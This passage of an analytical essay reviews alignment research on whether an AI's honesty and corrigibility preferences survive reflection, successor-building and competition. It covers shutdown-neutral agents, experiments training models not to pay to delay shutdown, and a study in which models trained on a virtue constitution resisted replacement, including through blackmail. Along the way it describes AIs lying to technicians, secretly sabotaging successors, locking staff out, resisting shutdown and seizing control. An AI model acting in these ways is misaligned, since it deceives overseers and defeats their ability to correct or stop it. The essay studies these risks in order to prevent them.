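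Lucassen and colleagues looked for both conditions in the models of the time. In one test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to solve quadratic equations by factoring, switching to the quadratic formula only if necessary. None of the equations could be solved by factoring. The researchers compared when a model switched with when it said, if interrupted, that it should switch. Another test looked for cycles in the models' preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models switched more consistently with what they said they should do, and their preferences were less stable. This is weak evidence about current systems, since the tests were preliminary and covered a few models that are now old. The first test also measured when models gave up a method for solving equations, which is very different from giving up honesty.

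### Building a successor without it

Gillen gave what he considers a better version of the reflection argument in the forum discussion. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants the same, because such a successor will keep more people alive, but an AI that won't commit murder need not build a successor that also refuses to. An agent therefore needs some extra mechanism to pass on its conduct preferences. *Deep Deceptiveness* describes an extreme case, in which an AI decides that it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. If the first AI leaves its deception-detecting parts out of the new one, those parts may not react, because leaving them out is not a deceptive act.

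Another participant replied that this depends on the preference. Suppose an AI values honesty and loyalty, and its developers ask it to build a successor with the same values and to tell them if it won't make a proper effort. Secretly leaving those values out would mean deceiving the developers now. Gillen agreed that this would be enough, but pointed out that it relies on the AI already robustly wanting to do what its developers ask. He thinks nobody knows how to build an AI in which that desire would survive a large increase in intelligence. The other participant also found it bizarre that an agent would endorse a norm for itself and not pass it on, since its own future self is a kind of successor.

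Byrnes suggested that people's ordinary idea of responsibility already covers successors. Someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has still been a bad friend, even though they didn't pull the trigger. He allowed that this idea might have loopholes or might not survive philosophical scrutiny.

Gillen suspects that such examples seem convincing because people's scruples come largely from concern for results. People who refuse to commit murder also want others not to suffer or die. He thinks a purer conduct preference is more like disgust at picking up insects. Someone may want to keep that disgust and still be happy to find, or build, somebody else to pick them up. Gillen says that when he wants to be a good friend, he mostly asks himself questions such as whether the other person will end up better off by their own standards. He also has some soft rules, such as respecting people's privacy,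 which guard against talking himself into something harmful.

This is a plausible account of much of friendship, but not all of it. Suppose a man could hire an actor to take his place, and the actor would be more attentive and make his friend happier. If the man cared only about how his friend's life went, he should hire the actor. If he did, most people would think he had stopped being a friend. His concern for his friend's welfare would help explain why he wants a good successor, but not why he wants to be there himself, or why he won't deceive his friend about the arrangement.

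### Four forms of honesty

Whether a dislike of lying survives depends a good deal on which lies it covers. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for each lie it covers, and faces two choices. In the first, a faulty software update will make the agent tell five lies next week unless it stops the update by telling a technician one lie today. The choice has no other effects. In the second, the agent can build a successor that will bring in 20 more vials, worth a point each, but will tell five lies.

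| Which lies the agent minds | Does it lie to the technician? | Does it build the successor? |
|---|---|---|
| The lie it is telling now | No (lying costs 10, honesty costs 0) | Yes (it gains 20) |
| Every lie it ever tells | Yes (lying costs 10, honesty costs 50) | No if the successor counts as itself (20 − 50 = −30), yes if not |
| Every lie anyone tells | Yes (lying costs 10, honesty costs 50) | No (20 − 50 = −30) |
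| Every lie it now tells or causes | No (lying costs 10, honesty costs 0) | No (20 − 50 = −30) |

An agent that dislikes only the lie it is telling now is honest with the technician, but this dislike gives it no reason to avoid building the successor. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid deleting the dislike itself, since deleting it isn't a lie. Gillen's argument applies fully to this agent.

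An agent that minds every lie it ever tells won't remove its dislike of lying, because it would then tell more lies. But it will deceive a technician to protect its future honesty, which its developers don't want. Whether it also minds a successor's lies depends on what it counts as itself. An updated copy with all its memories probably qualifies, and a new model that it trained from scratch probably doesn't. The agent therefore has a reason to make its successor different enough that the successor's lies don't count as its own.

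If the agent wants no one to lie, it has a strong reason to build an honest successor, just as an AI that wants people to live has a reason to build a successor that wants the same. But wanting no one to lie is a goal about outcomes, and it would give the agent a reason to seek power over what people say.

The agent that minds the lies it now tells or causes refuses both offers, which is probably what developers would want. But it needs a theory of what it causes, and the wrong theory would change its answers. If it counts itself as causing every lie that wouldn't have happened had it acted differently, then being honest with the technician would cause five lies, so it would lie to him. It would also count every stranger's lie that it could have prevented, which would make it much like the agent that minds everyone's lies. If it never counts a lie that another agent decides to tell, it would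 build the successor.

The agent could count lies that it contributes to and ignore those that it fails to prevent. This rule gives the answers in the table but handles other cases badly. If a supplier tends to lie about delivery dates, asking for a date counts as contributing to a lie. If the clinic's computers will install a dishonest successor at midnight unless the agent cancels the installation, the agent can let it happen because the rule ignores the successor's lies. Risk also matters, because almost any useful successor will probably lie at some point. For 20 vials, the agent would build one that it expected to lie fewer than two times.

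The legal definition of murder addresses similar problems by including intent as well as causal influence. An agent could likewise give more weight to lies it intends or plans for than to those it merely makes possible. Schuessler (2020) argues that moral rules of this kind rest on a restricted form of accountability, which belongs to particular agents and respects the separateness of persons. An agent with this view of accountability might hold itself accountable for a successor it designed to lie, but not for every liar it could have stopped. Someone would still have to specify the restriction, and a capable agent would have a reason to look for gaps in it.

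### The puzzle about minimizing violations

The agents that refuse to lie to the technician let five lies happen to avoid telling one. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a refusal makes sense, a problem they call the paradox of deontology. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Abe faces the same problem, because he could keep two other people from breaking promises by breaking one of his own. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013) describes similar cases that involve lying and killing.

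Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how someone who wants nobody to break a rule could refuse to break it when doing so would prevent more violations. One response is to treat violations as bad outcomes and minimize them, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that this is still a form of consequentialism. Applied to lying, it means caring about everyone's lies.

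In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler (1985) traces the puzzle to what he calls maximizing rationality. If someone accepts that a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational to choose the better option, other things being equal. A person who thinks lies are objectionable seems to have the goal of reducing their number. Refusing to tell one lie that would prevent five others defeats that goal. Scheffler stresses that people reason this way everywhere, so a person need not be a consequentialist to find the refusal strange.

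Philippa Foot tried to dissolve the puzzle by denying that breaking the rule leads to a better state of affairs. On her view, comparing states of affairs makes sense when we are deciding how to help people, because benevolence requires it. But justice limits what we may do out of benevolence, and calling a result reached through injustice "better" has no clear meaning outside consequentialist theory. Scheffler replies that people facing moral dilemmas understand perfectly well the claim that violating someone's rights would produce better results. He also restates the puzzle without mentioning states of affairs, using only the claims that breaking the rule will lead to fewer violations and that it would be preferable if there were none.

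Another answer gives each person a separate aim. Ann's aim is that Ann doesn't lie, and Ben's is that Ben doesn't, so Ann can let Ben lie without defeating her own aim. Scheffler agrees that egoism avoids the puzzle this way, since an egoist pursues his own advantage and needn't care whether other people achieve theirs. But he thinks morality can't avoid it as easily, because a moral theory has to explain why people should keep a rule when breaking it would benefit them. That explanation has to treat violations as objectionable from a wider point of view than the agent's own, which brings back the goal of having fewer violations.

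Scheffler's objection has less force against an artificial agent. Developers can have impersonal reasons for wanting an agent not to lie, while the agent simply prefers not to. It doesn't have to justify its preference from a moral point of view, any more than the egoist does. But giving each agent its own aim doesn't help when all the violations would be the agent's own, as with the faulty update. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) points out that separate aims give no guidance to someone who could kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. To refuse in such a case, an agent must care especially about what it is doing *now*, not only about what it does over its whole existence.

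Frances Kamm instead starts from the potential victim. On her view, rules against killing reflect people's inviolability, which depends on what others may do to them, not on what actually happens to them. If killing one person to prevent five killings were permissible, everyone would be less inviolable, including the five. Killing the one can't make anybody more inviolable, so the rule doesn't defeat its own purpose. Bruns (2021) defends a related theory that puts people's moral standing before what might happen to them. Because everyone has the same reason to respect that standing, the theory doesn't need a separate aim for each agent. One can still ask why this status should matter more than survival, since the five would presumably rather be less inviolable and alive.

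Hurley's answer relies on his distinction between reasons to act and reasons to bring it about that one acts. He supports it by comparing acting with believing. We look for good reasons to believe something, not for whichever beliefs would have the best effects. Suppose someone offered to teach a historian five truths if she would first come to believe one falsehood. The offer might be a reason to take a pill that made her believe it, but it wouldn't be evidence that the falsehood was true. She could refuse without being confused about the value of truth. If reasons for honesty work in a similar way, which is controversial, an agent can take them seriously without trying to maximize the number of honest statements.

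### Whether reflection must dissolve such rules

None of these answers has settled the matter, but the puzzle doesn't prove that a rational agent must give up its rules. Scheffler says the rules could be defended by showing either that they are compatible with maximizing rationality or that maximizing is only part of rationality. He didn't think anyone had fully succeeded at either, but he also held that failing to show compatibility wouldn't make the rules indefensible.

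When an agent reflects on why it minds lying, the result depends largely on the reason it finds. If it minds because lies leave people with false beliefs, it may conclude that telling one lie to prevent five is better, and change its rule. If it simply doesn't want to deceive the person it is talking to, it need not change its rule to prevent five later lies. Two agents that had always been equally honest could therefore reach opposite conclusions. The reflection argument holds only if agents generally find the first kind of reason, which the puzzle alone can't establish.

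A preference that covers only the present act has a further weakness, which doesn't depend on moral theory. Suppose someone offers the agent 5 vials today to commit itself to telling a lie tomorrow. The agent loses no points by making the commitment, because the commitment isn't itself a lie. Tomorrow it would lose 10 points by lying, so it would give up 9 vials to get out of the commitment. Accepting today and backing out tomorrow would leave it with a net loss of 4 vials. An agent that foresees this could decline the offer, but by its present standards it would do best to accept, delete its dislike of lying, and keep all 5 vials. An agent that minds the lies it causes would decline, because it would lose 10 points today by making the commitment.

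## Preferences designed to keep conduct stable

An agent that cares only about not lying now has no reason to preserve that preference for the future. If it instead cares about every lie it will ever tell, it may lie today to prevent more lies later. Several proposals try to avoid both problems by changing the form of the preference.

### Scoring each plan twice

Byrnes's planner considers many possible plans and gives each one two scores. One is for how well the plan fits a concept about the result, such as "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips". The other is for how well it fits the concept "the humans will remain in control". The planner picks the plan with the best combined score. Byrnes thinks people already plan with concepts of this kind. For example, "going to the football game" covers what someone does now and what they expect during the match and afterwards, and nobody has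 to turn it into a ranking of final states.

Suppose the clinic's agent gives each plan two scores from 0 to 1, one for the insulin it obtains and one for how much control staff keep over ordering.

| Plan | Insulin | Staff control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask staff to approve each order | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Order first and tell staff afterwards | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Delete the control score, then lock staff out | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

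The plan to delete the control score does badly because the agent uses its current scores to judge it, and the plan would leave staff with very little control. A plan to build a successor that ignores staff would fail for the same reason. This argument is a good answer to the worry that an agent would deliberately remove its own scruples. Byrnes admits that it doesn't cover an agent that loses them by accident, without considering a plan to remove them.

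The answer also depends on how the planner combines the scores. Byrnes suggests a weighted average "or something more complicated" but doesn't specify further. In the example, the agent asks for approval only if control has more than 60% of the weight. Between 25% and 60%, it orders first and tells staff afterwards. Below 25%, it deletes the control score and locks staff out. The clinic could instead reject any plan that scores below 0.8 for control, but someone would have to choose that threshold.

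One commenter objected that if developers train an agent to satisfy something that recognizes good conduct, fooling the recognizer becomes part of the agent's task. Byrnes replied with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges her plans, as she understands them, using the concept of saving it in her own head, so she would turn down a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded.

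Sally's example shows why a sincere planner wouldn't tamper with its own concept, but such a planner can still come across a plan that its concept misjudges. Byrnes gives Sally a colleague, Ahmed, who also wants to save the rainforest. They might disagree about whether it would count as saving the forest to move every tree and animal to another planet, or to destroy the forest and simulate it atom by atom. Each could then sincerely do something that the other considers a disaster.

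Byrnes hopes an AI could notice when some of the associations that make up a concept hold and others don't, as when the trees survive but the place doesn't. It could then rate the plan lower or ask a person. He calls this a hard, open problem, and he isn't sure that "the humans will remain in control" is exactly the right concept either. Because nobody has defined the concept formally, nobody can prove how the planner would behave in unfamiliar situations. A planner that searches through enough plans will probably find some that it misjudges using its concept, which is a more serious difficulty than deliberate self-modification.

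### Promoting honesty honestly

Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, proposes a rule for valuing qualities such as honesty and kindness: "promote x x-ingly". Someone who values kindness tries to bring about more of it, but by kind means. The essay models this on Terence Tao's account of mathematics, in which good work tends to lead to more good work.

The rule gives each action *a* a value of

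*f*(quality of *a*) + *g*(expected total quality of the agent's later actions, given *a*).

Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. Suppose *f* runs from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 3. A full lie scores 0 for present quality, so its total can't exceed 3. A fully honest act scores at least 10, even if it ruins the agent's future honesty. The agent will therefore refuse to tell a full lie, however large the future gain.

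The agent may still accept a small lapse, such as leaving out an awkward detail. Suppose full honesty scores 10 now and leaves the future term at 1.5, for a total of 11.5. The lapse scores 9 now but raises the future term to 2.7, for a total of 11.7, so the agent chooses the lapse. It would never accept one that lowered its current score by more than 3 points.

These limits apply to each choice separately, so they can fail to prevent harm that builds up over several choices. Suppose ten small lapses in a row would mislead the supplier as badly as a full lie, and the benefit arrives only after the tenth. Each lapse loses the agent 1 point now but keeps 1.2 points of future value attainable. If the agent expects hundreds of honest acts later, the remaining lapses barely reduce that future value, so it will make all ten, although it would have refused to tell the full lie.

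Grietzer adds that the world must be one where acting well usually promotes acting well later, about as effectively as any other method would. For example, someone who wants to be a great actor could first become president of the United States and then have the best directors lining up to help, but they could also start in a regional theatre, act well, and get invitations from better and better directors. The condition has to hold only in ordinary circumstances. It can fail in odd cases, such as when a billionaire offers 100 billion dollars to mathematics if a leading mathematician will do some long division by hand.

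Where it does hold, success should strengthen good conduct. If a government promotes democracy through a secret police and pays them for each enemy of democracy they report, the police may come to distort its work. Democratic methods carry less of this risk because each success also strengthens democratic habits. This is a plausible reason to expect stability, but Grietzer supports it with examples rather than experiments.

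A successor that behaves badly is a useful test case, because acting well now may then lead to acting badly later. Suppose that the developers ask the agent to build a replacement that will take over all its work and usually lie, and that the agent counts the replacement's actions as its own later actions.

| Response | Honesty now | Honesty later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it as asked | 10 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
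| Refuse openly | 10 | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| Agree, then secretly sabotage the work | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The agent openly refuses to build the dishonest replacement. If it couldn't refuse, it would build the replacement rather than deceive its developers. Both choices seem reasonable. But if the agent doesn't count a replacement's actions as its own, any replacement would end its future honesty, so it would also refuse to build an honest one.

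The rule does worse if the agent also wants vials. The agent loses only 2.4 points by building the dishonest replacement, so it would agree to do so for extra vials worth 3 points. The low limit that stops the agent from lying to protect its future honesty also lets it give up that honesty for a small gain. Developers could count building a liar as a dishonest act, with a penalty of up to 10 points. They would then have to decide which lies count as caused by the agent, a problem that also arises for an agent that cares about every lie it now tells or causes.

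The future term also gives the agent a reason to stay switched on, since it can't act honestly after shutdown. It wouldn't lie to prevent shutdown, but it could do so in ways that don't involve lying, such as locking a door. Grietzer would apply the same rule to corrigibility, so that resisting correction would count as bad conduct now. This helps only if whatever rates the agent's actions can recognize resistance, and Byrnes's planner has the same difficulty with human control.

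### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a third approach, which doesn't require an AI to have good values. He offers it as a last line of defence, in case developers fail to make an AI want what they want and also fail to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Because both of those aims depend on complicated human preferences, he looks for a simpler condition that should be easier to train.

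The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. If it wants paperclips, it prefers making five to making four when both trajectories last ten steps, but has no preference between making five in ten steps and making a million in twenty.

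Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Unlike ordinary indifference, this lack of preference can survive a small improvement to either option. For example, someone with no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream might still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Economists call such preferences incomplete. An agent that was merely indifferent about when it shut down would have a reason to resist shutdown as soon as a longer life became slightly more attractive.

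Real choices involve uncertainty, so the theorem concerns lotteries over trajectories. Its main conditions are:

1. The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to exactly the same set of lengths. This follows from POST and three further conditions on choice.
2. If the agent has no preference between several results, it won't pay to change their probabilities. Someone who likes five flavours equally well won't bribe the ice-cream seller to rig a wheel that picks one.
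3. The agent never chooses an option when it prefers another that is available.
4. Resisting shutdown is costly. For every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that the agent likes at least as much whatever the length turns out to be, and likes more for at least one length.

The first two conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. All four conditions together imply that it never resists shutdown.

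Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it shuts down early and 100 if it shuts down late. Resisting shutdown lowers its utility by 1 either way, but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%.

| Choice | Utility if early | Utility if late | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 100 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 |
| Resist shutdown | 9 | 99 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 |

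An agent that maximizes expected utility resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares 10 with 9 and 100 with 99, finds that allowing shutdown is better in both cases, and allows it. It knows that resisting would probably work, but given its preferences, that doesn't affect its choice.

The fourth condition can fail. Suppose that if the agent resisted and survived, it would learn that it was more powerful than it thought, which would raise its late utility to 120. Resisting is now worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. For such cases, Thornley derives a stronger rule under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each length, ignoring how likely each length is. Allowing shutdown scores 10 + 100 = 110 and resisting scores 9 + 120 = 129, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that it would put very little effort into resisting,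 because surviving with less effort would be even better evidence of its power. Such a weak attempt would probably fail, but the reply depends heavily on what the agent believes.

An agent can also arrange in advance to resist shutdown, for example by building a robot that would resist on its behalf if a coin toss brought good news. In one of Thornley's examples, the robot leaves the agent's expected utility at 2 if shutdown comes early and raises it from 2.5 to about 3.3 if it comes late. The agent builds the robot if doing so uses up no utility. If building it uses up 1 unit, the figures fall to 1 and about 2.3, and the agent doesn't build it. Developers would therefore have to ensure that making such commitments uses up a lot of utility.

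POST doesn't stop an agent from building other agents either. In a forum discussion, Thornley acknowledged that the agent would build them if doing so seemed useful enough for every possible trajectory length. He expects exact copies of the agent to be neutral too, and points out that the agent wouldn't go to extra trouble to hide what it was doing.

### What neutrality costs

A neutral agent can be reckless. In another example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns more both with early shutdown ($2 against $1) and without it ($102 against $101), so a neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent won't resist, so people can then shut it down and train it to dislike stealing.

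*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept your money. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case and answers that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the two situations to the other. A POST-agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

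That defends the agent's rationality, but Thorstad's main complaint is about performance. Suppose an agent in a small maze can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that gives it time to reach a coin worth 4. An agent trained simply to collect coins presses the button and earns 4. A POST-agent picks the shorter or longer run at random and earns 3 on average. If the distant coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Both agents are fully useful by the proposal's own measure, which compares each result with the best possible one for the run length the agent chose.

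Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting, because he thinks existing arguments don't show that catastrophic resistance is likely. An AI that cared about people's preferences would treat an urgent request to shut down as a sign that continuing was dangerous, but POST is meant for cases in which developers have failed to build such an AI.

The tax also applies only to shutdown itself. A neutral robot will still wait for a gap in the traffic, because being hit by a car wouldn't count as shutdown. In an example with four steps remaining, crossing at once gives the robot a 50% chance of earning 1 unit at each step, or 2 units on average. Waiting uses up the first step but earns it 3 units for certain, so it waits.

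### Whether others could exploit the gaps

Agents with incomplete preferences may be open to exploitation. Suppose an agent expects a long life in which it makes 100 paperclips. Someone offers to swap this for a short life with 10. The agent has no preference between the two, so it might accept. They then offer to swap that for a long life with 90 paperclips, and it might accept again. It now has something it likes less than what it started with. Critics infer that a capable agent would complete its preferences to protect itself.

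Thornley answers that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. For example, it could refuse any option it likes less than one it has already given up. It would then reject the final swap and keep its incomplete preferences. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice depends on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that developers need to know only whether an agent can choose this way, and it clearly can. This is a convincing answer to the claim that exploitation forces an agent to complete its preferences. Developers would still have to train the agent to stick to its plans.

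### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested a reward that encourages agents to vary the length of their trajectories. An agent plays the same game several times without remembering its earlier choices, and earns less whenever it repeats a length. In a simplified version with two rounds, an agent that plays perfectly earns 1 per round, but only 0.9 in the second round if it repeats the length it chose in the first. Always choosing the long game earns 1.9 in total. Choosing at random earns 1.95 on average, the most an agent with no memory can earn.

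The researchers trained small agents to collect coins in mazes. On new mazes, these agents varied the length of their runs much more than agents with ordinary rewards, and collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written choices. Before training, Qwen chose the longer option 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%. Afterwards, both chose it about half the time and almost always picked the better option for each length.

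In a harder test, the models could pay to delay shutdown, a kind of choice they hadn't seen in training. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of questions on which paying was the most likely answer fell from 59% to under 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

These results show that training can reduce the tendency even in an unfamiliar kind of choice. But a neutral agent should never pay, and these models still gave paying a substantial probability. In control questions, Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so was free or beneficial, so it may have learned a general aversion rather than neutrality. Cullen and colleagues tested small models that picked answers to written questions, not agents that could actually interfere with their own shutdown.

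### Training for virtue or obedience

Developers could instead train a general character and hope that good conduct follows. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, compared three written constitutions. The Virtuous one draws on Aristotle's ethics and prescribes honesty and justice, but also autonomy, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence. The Subordinate one prescribes obedience and acceptance of an assigned role, and the Generic one prescribes being helpful and harmless. For each constitution, the researchers had a model criticize and revise answers to risky requests, then trained other models on the revised answers.

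They then asked the trained models about 779 statements, such as whether they would want as much power and influence as possible. Virtuous models gave the most answers that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, and Subordinate models gave the fewest. But a model trained to obey people is also easier for bad people to use, and the Subordinate models did worst on ordinary harmful requests, such as help with weapons or harassment. The Virtuous models did about as well as the Generic ones on these requests.

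The difference also appeared in behaviour. Larger models worked in simulated offices where a user pressed them to give up a power, or where emails revealed a plan to replace or restrict them. Virtuous models resisted more than Subordinate ones.

Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that these two kinds of safety trade off against each other. Their evidence supports a trade-off between their Virtuous and Subordinate constitutions, but the paper's title claims much more. The Virtuous constitution told models to value autonomy, so it isn't surprising that they defended it. The email test counted both blackmail and asking for a decision to be reconsidered as acting against the decision, although most people would want an AI to be able to ask. The researchers also acknowledge that their measures don't show what such an AI would ultimately want.

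The study gives developers a reason to be careful with broad instructions to be wise or virtuous, which may also make an AI more willing to stand its ground. It doesn't show that honesty or kindness makes an AI resist control, because the training combined those qualities with independence.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a similar comparison that included models trained on consequentialist and deontological principles. The Virtuous model was again the safest on harmful requests and the Subordinate model the least safe, while the other two did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence about whether rule-based principles make conduct more stable than results-based ones, because complying with most harmful requests seems wrong under both.

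## Whether competition between agents favours pure outcome goals

An agent's standards of conduct could survive training and its own reflection, and the agent could still lose to rivals that have no such standards. If a supplier sells its last vials to whichever agent tells the most alarming story, the honest agent's clinic goes without. The competition argument generalizes from cases like this:

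1. Agents differ in how far their preferences about conduct limit what they will do.
2. These limits cost an agent influence, such as money, customers or computing power.
3. Influence compounds, because agents use it to gain more, or because people copy the agents that have the most.
4. The least limited agents therefore come to dominate.

To conclude that the dominant agents will care only about outcomes, one also has to assume that agents with pure outcome goals are the least limited.

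Hendrycks (2023) gives an evolutionary version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In his example, companies give their AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company tells its agent not to get *caught* breaking the law. That agent may seldom commit a crime, but it has every option the law-abiding agent has and a few more, so it does better whenever a crime would help it reach its goal and go unnoticed. Other companies then copy this approach.

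Natural selection can occur outside biology, because it needs only variation between agents, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast each kind spreads. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

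Δ*Z* = (Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w* × *d*]) / *W*.

Here *z* is an agent's trait, *Z* is its average, *w* is the number of copies the agent leaves, *W* is the average of *w*, and *d* is how much the copies' trait differs from the original's. Suppose half of all agents refuse to lie (*z* = 1) and leave 1.05 copies each, while the rest (*z* = 0) leave 1.06. The covariance of *w* and *z* is −0.0025, so if the copies are exact, the share that refuses to lie falls from 50% to about 49.8% in one generation.

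The second term in the equation covers changes made in copying. If developers retrained one in 200 of the dishonest copies to be honest, that would slightly more than offset the loss. If they retrained one in 100, dishonest agents would gradually disappear. The argument therefore depends on Hendrycks's further premise that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to make AI safe. Hendrycks expects people to lose more control once AI agents design their own successors, which they may do very quickly. At one generation a day, a thousand generations would take less than three years.

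### When a small handicap matters

Suppose two agents each start with 100 units of resources. The agent with fewer scruples grows its resources by 6% a year, while the other's scruples put it at some disadvantage. How far the second agent falls behind depends on the kind of disadvantage.

| What the scruples cost | Freer agent's lead after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of resources, once | 1.11 times | 1.11 times |
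| 1 unit every year | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 percentage point of growth every year | 2.6 times | about 13,000 times |
| 1 point of growth, but trust earns it back | none | none |

The second and third agents both grow by 5% in the first year. But a fixed payment, like the salary of one compliance officer, matters less as an agent gets richer, while turning away a constant share of profitable business costs it more. The freer agent's lead therefore keeps widening only if the cost recurs and grows with the agent.

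An agent loses nothing by being honest when the honest option is also the best one. If the clinic's agent could get 500 vials by lying and 450 by asking honestly on one order in ten, and could get 500 honestly on each of the other nine, being honest would lose it 1% of its vials overall. That loss compounds only if getting more vials leads to more influence, for example because other clinics adopt the agent with the best record.

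The limited agent also keeps getting richer as it falls behind. Growing at 5% a year, it has about 131 times its original resources after a century. Its smaller share hurts it only if the two agents compete for something scarce, or if the richer agent can use its lead to take the limited agent's resources.

Competition may also end before a small handicap has much effect. If the limited agent starts with 20% more than its rival, the rival needs about 19 years to catch up. An agent that gained lasting control within that time would face no further selection, so it would only need to be driven by outcomes enough to win, and could still have many preferences about conduct. Competition therefore need not continue until only pure outcome goals are left. But the decisive step might be one that scruples forbid, such as deceiving a government or seizing its computers, and then even a slightly limited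 agent could lose to one willing to take that step.

### Using the same means as a rival

A limited agent need not fall behind if it can do whatever its rivals do. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and that AI systems with goals people don't share control the other 1%. If people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as those AI systems, the contest is symmetrical. All 100 parties should then end up with equal influence, so people would keep 99% of the total.

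The symmetry depends on people having an equivalent for every strategy the AI systems could use. For many strategies they do. For example, someone who wants paperclips and someone who wants hospitals can both begin by making money in the same way and decide later how to spend it.

This is a strong argument that an agent's final goals need not put it at a disadvantage, but a much weaker argument that its preferences over means need not. For example, an honest company can build the same factory as a rival but can't commit the same fraud. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and the last includes scruples about how to acquire resources. If the scruples are strong, the assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He doubts this will make a large difference, because most of what people care about in the short term is compatible with defending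 themselves and gaining resources, but he isn't confident.

Threats are another strategy that some agents can't copy. A group with 1% of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. Those who hold the other 99% can't answer with the same threat.

Some other differences reduce an agent's influence only once. If the AI systems put everything into influencing the future and people put in a tenth of what they have, the AI systems' share of that influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano points out that this loss doesn't change how the competition works afterwards, and that a majority might recover it by taxing savers. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, replied that a one-time loss could still waste much of the universe's potential value. That is a fair point about the stakes, but it doesn't support the claim that limited agents will eventually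 lose all their influence.

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, Carlsmith asks what would happen if developers could give an AI any values they liked without extra resources. The values themselves might still put the AI at a disadvantage, for example by leading it to refuse to lie or steal, avoid strategies that cause suffering, or spend time thinking about whether its aims are good.

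Carlsmith separates this from problems that agreements can solve. In an arms race, every party would prefer that they all had fewer weapons, so they have a reason to negotiate. But an agent could have what he calls "locust-like" values, wanting only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Slowing down would defeat its purpose, so it would have no reason to agree to it.

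An agent that only wants paperclips has a pure outcome goal and no scruples, but it would still lose such a race because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, not burn it. The locust cares at least partly about what it does along the way. Unrestricted competition would favour whatever preferences produce the most growth, and these need not be pure outcome goals.

Carlsmith admits the example is a little unfair, since he could choose the rival that would cause the most trouble, and real competition might never produce such a rival. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and there could be three agents where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If so, competition may not always favour the same kind of agent, and an agent with few limits might do well in one setting and badly in another.

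### When scruples win partners

Limits can also earn an agent influence. The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie, but people have good reason to trust someone they know blushes. More generally, people can benefit from tastes that commit them to doing things they will later have a selfish reason not to do.

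Suppose a supplier can send an agent goods worth 10 before the agent pays. The agent can turn them into goods worth 20, and has promised to pay the supplier 13 and keep 7. An agent that cares only about its own gains will keep all 20, so a supplier who knows this sends nothing and the agent gets nothing. But if the supplier can see that the agent would hate to cheat, it sends the goods and gains 3. The honest agent then gains 7, more than the selfish one, because it would refuse to keep all 20.

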